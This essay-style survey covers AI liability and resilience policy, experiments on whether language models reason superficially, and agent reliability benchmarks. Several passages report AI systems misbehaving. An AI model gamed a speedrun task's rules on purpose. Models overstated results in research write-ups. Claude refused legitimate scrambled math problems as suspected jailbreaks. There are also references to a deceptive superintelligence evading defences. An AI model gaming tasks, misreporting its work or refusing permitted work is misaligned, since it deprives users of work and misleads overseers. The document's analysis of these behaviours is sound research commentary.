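If investigators can trace only a third of such accidents to the company responsible, its expected bill falls to about $33 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. The same happens if every accident is traceable but the company has only $2 billion to lose, which cuts its expected bill to $20 million. The economist Steven Shavell called this second difficulty the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Liability would not deter an accident that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

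Harm from some technologies is already hard to trace. Investigators can usually establish whether faulty brakes caused a crash, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. If someone reads bad medical advice from a chatbot, ignores a symptom and dies a year later, their family may never connect the death to the advice. Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, concludes that companies building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes.

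Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts could correct some of this by awarding punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk it took before a catastrophe happened, because afterward it might not have the money and there might be no court to make it pay. This works only if a smaller accident comes first, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a deceptive superintelligence would avoid causing one.

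Zuckerberg's argument therefore holds for harms like Moffatt's, at least when they are large enough to sue over, but fails for the catastrophes that prompted the call to slow down.

### The reply on resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because it protects people even from attackers who ignore the law and from models that leak or come from abroad. They don't rest their case on liability, which they say is hard to apply when the cause of a harm is uncertain and may discourage useful development.

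Kapoor and Narayanan use computer security as their main precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars of damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, installed fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't ban computers. Security researchers also had programs that found flaws far faster than any person could. Attackers could freely get these programs too, but defenders could use them with better access to their own systems.

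Kapoor and Narayanan want the same kind of help for hospitals, schools and power grids. They would guard against biological weapons by having suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments track dangerous materials. These measures would be useful even if AI never made such an attack easier, which is an advantage over a treaty that depends on a disputed forecast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience also matters for harms that build up gradually, with no single catastrophe.

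In the complaint against OpenAI, Bonta argues that it is unfair for the public to bear the cost of protecting itself from "AI companies' unsafe experiments". Resilience moves much of that cost from the developer to everyone who owns a computer. Governments could tax AI companies to pay for the defences, but somebody would still have to build them before the attacks came.

Governments have so far done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan call their record underwhelming and say they had seen no concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides support. They blame a political system in which restricting a few companies is easier than coordinating thousands of institutions. Their argument shows that resilience would be a good policy, but deploying now is much riskier if governments don't adopt it.

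Resilience also depends on society surviving the first catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that strong defences would make a catastrophe less likely as well as less damaging, because a misaligned AI would have to get past the same security as a human attacker. That is plausible for systems somewhat more capable than today's, but it doesn't address the concern of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to defeat any defence people could build.

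One of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would make that danger worse if it is real. They favour wider access to powerful models, including versions whose weights anyone can download, so that defenders can use them and no company has too much power. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But a change would come too late for models already downloaded.

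## Whether the failures show superficial processing

Critics of language models point to mistakes that no competent person would make, and infer that the models work only with surface patterns. A strange mistake is weak evidence by itself, because a system can have learned a rule and still misapply it. Researchers have therefore designed experiments to distinguish failing to learn a rule from misapplying it.

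### How to test for a learned rule

A child who has learned to add up a shopping bill can do it whatever the shopper's name is and whatever the eggs cost. To test a model for the same kind of ability, researchers take a problem it can solve, change details that don't affect the rule for solving it, and compare the scores. If the score stays about the same, the model has probably learned something general. If it falls, the model may have learned a shortcut, as the chest X-ray networks did.

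But a score can fall for other reasons. The new problem may be longer or more ambiguous, involve harder arithmetic, or need a longer answer than the model can write. A good experiment holds these things constant, and most of the disputes below are about whether the researchers did this.

### School arithmetic with altered details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular benchmark into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They then filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models.

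Changing the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered many scores. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87% on the original 100 problems to 79% on the variants. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored 95% on both. Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the declines are not significant under the test their critics prefer.

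Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between the 50 sets of problems as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3 points. But a model with a fixed 79% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of about 4 points by luck alone, so this variation is weak evidence of fragile reasoning.

Their result on irrelevant information is much stronger. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on problems with a clause like this:

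| Model | Variants without the clause | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

A schoolchild might make some of these mistakes too, because teachers rarely put irrelevant numbers in a problem. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated ones. Ambiguity can't explain all the failures, though, because most models did no better when the researchers showed them eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause.

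*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt this test with controls for length. An extra clause without a number had no measurable effect. A filler clause with a number lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and a clause that seemed relevant lowered it by roughly 10. Length therefore did not explain the decline. The models were using numbers just because they appeared in the problem, as a superficial method would. However, the effect was far smaller than the worst declines reported in 2024.

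Stronger models resist this kind of distraction better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and applied seven kinds of change at increasing strength. Adding distracting material caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and not in the later o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Harsher changes on newer models

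School arithmetic is now too easy to reveal much about the best models. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from the AIME, a hard American competition for secondary-school students, and disguised the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, swapping terms for their opposites, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. In nearly every case they told the model how to undo the disguise, so a person with pen and paper could have recovered the original.

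On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models that anyone can download did far worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero when the disguise broke words into single letters. Part of that loss may come from the test's limit on answer length, since Golikov and colleagues counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training led it to treat the scrambled text as an attempted jailbreak. Anyone who looked only at the score would conclude that Claude reasons much worse than GPT-5.4.

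Even the resilient models had weak points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth across the grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down. The instructions were equally simple, so this is the kind of brittleness that critics describe. The gap probably has more to do with how models read text than with how they do mathematics, because models read tokens in order and a vertical layout separates the letters of each word.

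*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) changed the reasoning rather than the question, giving models partial solutions that contained errors and measuring how often the final answer was still right. GPT-5.2 scored 98% with or without the errors in one comparison, and two Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash were also almost unaffected. This undermines LeCun's argument that errors build up over a long answer.

### Puzzles that grow

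A different test makes a puzzle larger without changing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The same method works at every size, so someone who knows it should be able to solve larger versions.

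In *The Illusion of Thinking*, also from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed to almost zero on larger ones, at around 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

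Many people took this as proof that the models could not reason. Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with three objections, in a comment that he says Claude mostly wrote:

- **Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, but Apple had marked models wrong for not solving it.
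- **Length of the answer.** The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- **Success in another format.** When Lawsen asked for a program that solves 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks, and pointed out that the collapse starts well below either limit. In the 8-disk puzzle, models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40 of 255, with most of their output space unused. So output limits explain the failures on the largest towers, but not where the collapse begins.

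Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, which removes the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, where most of Apple's models had already collapsed. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leave very few ways to solve the puzzle, so the number of pairs was not what made a crossing hard.

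Occasional slips may explain the remaining collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time and a single error ruins the solution. It will solve 5 disks 86% of the time, 8 disks 28% of the time, and 10 disks 0.6% of the time. Its score collapses even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that this kind of calculation fits the data on a 10-disk puzzle whose shuffled labels rule out a memorised answer.

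#### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Newer models still collapse on long calculations when they have to do everything in text. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this across nine puzzles, with GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro among the models tested. The best experiment on the cause is in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026).

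One test used random logical formulas, each built from many small clauses. The model received the clauses found so far and 32 rows of new data, and had to work out the next clause. The known clauses scrambled the data, so the model first had to calculate and cancel the effect of each one. A random guess had a 1 in 220 chance of being right. The formulas were new, so the model could not have memorised them.

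| Known clauses | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures in the last row were server errors. A further check on two smaller models shows that accuracy depended on running the code. When Koplow and colleagues left a working program in view but did not let the models run it, accuracy fell to below 1%.

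A model has to represent the general procedure to write a program that works for 255 clauses. Its failure without the program is like that of a person who can explain long division but gets lost dividing a 200-digit number by hand. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against allowing tools, because a student who passes an integration exam with software has not shown an understanding of integration. That objection is fair when the software already contains the method, but much weaker when the student has to write the software.

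### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also give the right answers without learning why they are right. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. The model predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

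Newton's law of gravity produces those orbits, so the researchers checked whether the network had learned it. They trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The formula should have made the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Instead, the search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. It found the correct law when applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

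The same researchers found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when they had to reconstruct the board, they often made errors that didn't change which moves were legal. They had learned only as much about the board as the training task required. Networks that had learned more about the board also did better on new tasks, so the shallowness mattered in practice.

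This is the clearest case of superficial learning among these experiments, because neither the answer format nor an ambiguous question can explain the failure. But it doesn't show that transformers can't learn laws. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the positions. Vafa's team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated label, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were close together.

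Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise during training. The network then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer use older ones to continue the curve, and it developed an internal representation of the forces. A network that predicts well may therefore have learned either a law or a shortcut, and small design choices can determine which.

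### What researchers find inside language models

The orbit network was tiny and was trained only on orbits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the calculations inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find out what it had learned. They looked for internal signals that correspond to recognisable ideas, then changed those signals to see whether the answer changed as expected.

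Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Signals for Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas signals with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. A model that had merely memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin" would have no middle step to replace.

The model also planned ahead when it wrote rhymes. Before starting the second line of a couplet, it already had signals for words that could end the line, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model only picks a plausible next word.

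Its arithmetic was less orderly. To add 36 and 59, one set of signals estimated the rough size of the answer while another calculated its last digit, 5. The second set was also active when the model calculated a year in a journal citation, so it was a reusable procedure and not a stored answer. Yet when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

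These findings refute the strongest version of the superficiality claim, that the model has only associations between words. They don't show that the model always does more than associate words. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and it is easier to find a tidy procedure where one exists than to prove that a messy answer was produced without one.

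### Unfamiliar games

A model that only matched patterns from its training data should do badly at games it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, consists of such games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games, but the best models available in March scored under 1%. In mid-2026, ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test, still described the games as hard for AI.

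By September, GPT-6 Astra was scoring 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a slightly different run, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. It created a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan sequences of moves. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than machines for longer.

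The same model scored only 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup. Mowshowitz reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup in November and 100% on the adapted one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes from the September gap between the earlier model's two scores that the higher one came from the harness, the software around the model, rather than from the model itself.

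The standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Neither change gives the model any information about the games. A person who had to forget their thoughts after each move, keeping only a few notes, would also play worse, so the adapted score is the better measure of whether the model can work out new rules. The standard score is more relevant to anyone who will use the model without those changes. The gap between the scores also shows that the ability depends heavily on the surrounding software, which critics are right to emphasise.

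ARC Prize itself does not consider the result proof of general intelligence. The games are small, they respond the same way every time, and each has a definite goal.

### Open problems in mathematics

Games designed for people may reward familiar kinds of thinking. Unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test because no solution exists for a model to have copied.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

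Other results followed quickly. OpenAI mentions in its post on ARC-AGI-3 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution showed that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

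We can tell that these proofs are new without understanding how the models found them. People who think the models' processing is superficial can reply that the models recombine techniques from the literature and get many attempts. But mathematicians also recombine techniques, and "pattern matching" is not much of a criticism if it can settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years.

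### Research without a quick check

AI research is a good place to test the limits of this ability, because models are trained on a great deal of it and companies badly want to automate it. The results there are much more mixed.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which several models tried to find a faster way to train a small image classifier to a required standard. Anthropic's Fable beat the human record, cutting the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on it. Fable also broke the spirit of the rules, partly on purpose, so people had to regrade its work to separate the real gains from the false ones, even though the task had a clear score.

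Inventing a new method was much harder. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they already knew of it.

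The human method is a demanding standard, because it was one of the best ideas in its field and most researchers would not have found it either. But the models had money, time and a measurable goal, and they did not come close to it. The agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested also failed at open-ended work, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists a lack of creativity and judgment among such agents' limits.

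Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported in July that models struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. That result predates GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, so it may be out of date.

### General superficiality or unevenness

If language models are superficial in general, they should struggle when a familiar problem is made to look different, and they should make no progress on problems nobody has solved. The first prediction described most models in 2024 well and is still true of many smaller ones. It is mostly false of the best models of 2026, though Gemini's trouble with vertical text shows that odd gaps remain. The second prediction has proved completely false in mathematics.

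The evidence better supports the claim that models' abilities are uneven. Models are strongest where answers are quick and easy to check, as with a proof, a program or a game, because developers can use the checks to reward good answers in training and the model can use them to correct itself while it works.

However, checkability only partly explains the gap. Epoch AI's task had a measurable result, but each measurement took an experiment, and the model had no guidance on which of countless ideas to test. The important difference may be how much a model can learn from each attempt and how many attempts it can make. If so, the gap may not be permanent, and it could narrow as experiments require fewer resources or as models get better at choosing them.

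If Marcus and other critics give up the word "superficial", they can no longer argue that the whole technology is a dead end, but they keep most of their practical argument. A hospital that hears a model has solved a famous geometry problem has learned very little about whether it will read patients' notes correctly, and would have to test it on such notes to find out.

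## Whether reliability improves as capability grows

A hospital that tests a model on its own notes might find that the model reads 80% of them correctly. This score doesn't show whether the model would read the same note the same way tomorrow, or whether it is less confident about the notes it misreads. A more capable model could score higher without improving in either respect.

### Two agents with the same score

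Suppose agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time. A always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while B has an 80% chance of solving each task. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. A scores 1 because its *p* is always 1 or 0, while B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

Suppose systems A and B both succeed 80% of the time on average. A always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while B has an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at any task. If someone runs every task five times, A will succeed all five times on 80% of the tasks, but B will do so on only about 33% (0.8⁵). Users can learn which tasks not to give A, but they can't predict which of B's attempts will fail.

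Five runs are too few to measure this precisely. An inconsistent agent often looks steadier over a few attempts than it is, so B would score about 0.49 on average.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

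Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made a fifth of the calls to software tools fail, and changed the format of data, for instance from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Does the same task end the same way each time? | Low, with no dependable gain across both benchmarks |
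| Mix of actions | Does the agent take the same kinds of action? | Fairly high |
| Order of actions | Does it take them in the same order? | Clearly lower than the mix |
| Resources | Does each attempt cost about the same? | Varies a lot, especially on GAIA |
| Tool faults | Does it cope when a tool fails? | Near the maximum |
| Changed formats | Does it cope when data looks different? | Near the maximum |
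| Rewording | Does it cope with a rephrased request? | Differs widely between models, with modest recent gains |
| Calibration | Is it right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident? | Much improved |
| Discrimination | Is it more confident when it succeeds than when it fails? | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Brier score | How far is its confidence from the actual result? | Improved on τ-bench |
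| Compliance | Does it keep to its rules? | Much improved |
| Harm | How bad are the violations? | Mostly low to moderate, occasionally severe |

Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways and don't always use the same one.

An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which is called discrimination. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Princeton's dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists discrimination scores between 0.54 and 0.75, where chance would give 0.5. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, has the lowest of these scores, 0.54.

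Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in capability. That conclusion depends partly on their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness scores on the dashboard range from 0.84 to 0.99, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Success rates range from 17% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but these are different scales, so the smaller range for reliability doesn't prove that it improved more slowly.

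In the same table, the most capable agents appear more consistent. The four with the highest success rates scored between 0.81 and 0.87 for consistent outcomes, and ten of the other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.73. The remaining agent scored 0.80, but it succeeded on only 17% of tasks, so its consistency came mostly from repeated failure.

The evidence from GAIA supports their conclusion better. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate there than earlier models but no more reliable. In late November 2026 these two and Gemini 3.5 Flash were still the newest models on the dashboard, which had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or any Gemini 4 model.

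The team also had to fix its own tests. An earlier consistency formula scored a task zero unless all five attempts agreed. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file they had access to or on public websites. The published version corrects the formula and closes the leaks the team found.

Rabanser and colleagues list further limitations. They used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested.

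One objection is that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks. As long as models still fail, two with the same success rate can differ in reliability as much as A and B do. The difference matters more when an agent acts alone than when a person checks its work.

### How errors add up over long tasks

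LeCun's formula for errors in long answers also applies to an agent's steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy per step to 99.9% would raise its success rate on the 100-step task to 90%, so a gain that is barely noticeable on short tasks can make a large difference on long ones.

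As with long answers, the formula underestimates the success rate of an agent that can correct itself. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and it finishes the 20-step task 98% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the steps are independent. But an agent that misreads the request may get every later step wrong, while one that understands the task may get nearly all of them right. Multiplying success rates is therefore a poor substitute for testing agents on long tasks.

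METR tests AI agents by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving the agents the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish much faster than people.

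| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

The GPT-5 figures, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed from METR, come from an older version of the test. The Opus figures predate March 2026, when METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20%. Even after a 20% cut, Opus's 50% horizon would be about 11 times its 80% horizon. Most other reasonable changes to METR's modelling would lower the 50% figure, and many would raise the 80% figure, so the true gap is probably smaller.

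The 80% horizon grew about a hundredfold in three years. This is strong evidence that newer models fail much less often on software tasks of a given length. It is compatible with Princeton's results, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures stay hard to predict. Users also tend to give better models longer tasks, which raises the failure rate again.

METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. It was therefore somewhere between agents A and B.

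Many uses need far better than 80% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the existing curves to 99% gives unreliable estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-5 and 9 seconds for Opus 4.6, although Opus is clearly the better model. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar upward trend, but nobody has measured that directly.

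By May 2026 METR was warning that its time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed their doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single estimate.

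Equal multiples on the chart also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

#### Work outside the benchmark

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

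In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam projected the benchmark horizons from a general index of capability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. But differences this large are a good reason not to equate a one-hour benchmark horizon with an hour of somebody's job.

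### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation.

Pre-training makes some errors unavoidable for a model that always answers. Unlike spelling, strangers' birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pre-training.

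Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 30% sure will earn 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by admitting doubt. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

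"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one. A guess at 30% confidence would then lose 1.8 points on average, while an answer at 90% would gain 0.6.

OpenAI's summary of the paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

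The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model does *not* answer correctly. For the two OpenAI models above, the same calculation gives 99% (75/76) and 33% (26/78).

In autumn 2026 the rates differed widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 50% in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*), and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% in November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*).

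Astra's 59% rate measures how often it guesses when it doesn't know the answer, not how much of what it writes is false. A model that knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about 12 wrong answers. A model that knows only 40 and guesses on 30% of the rest gives 18. Anyone choosing a model therefore needs to see how much it knows as well as how often it guesses.

Guessing rates don't fall steadily as capability rises. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's general index but guessed more often, and Astra, one of the strongest models available, guessed most often. A gap between 4% and 59% is too large to dismiss, though small differences may mean little because the firm ran the models at different effort settings.

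This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, which implies that rewarding caution should make a model more cautious even if it is no more capable. But a model can hold back its wrong answers only if it can tell them from its right ones, and Princeton researchers found that this ability, called discrimination, had not improved on GAIA.

### Systematic and random errors

Statisticians divide error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias, while one that gives a different wrong reading each morning has variance. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in language models by asking the same questions many times. In the simplest version of this split, the average squared error equals bias² plus variance. The paper defines a model's "incoherence" as the share of its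 error that comes from variance.

The researchers tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models were usually more coherent on easy questions, but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to take steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks increased in size, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

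Random errors are easier to reduce by repetition. If agent B answers a yes-or-no question five times independently and someone takes the majority answer, its accuracy rises from 80% to 94%. Repetition doesn't help agent A, because it gives the same wrong answers every time. But a tester can find A's faults by trying each kind of task once, whereas B may pass a test and then fail on the same task in use.

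For safety, the worst systematic error is the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, which Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Random errors are more likely to cause accidents, such as an agent losing track of its task while controlling machinery. Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

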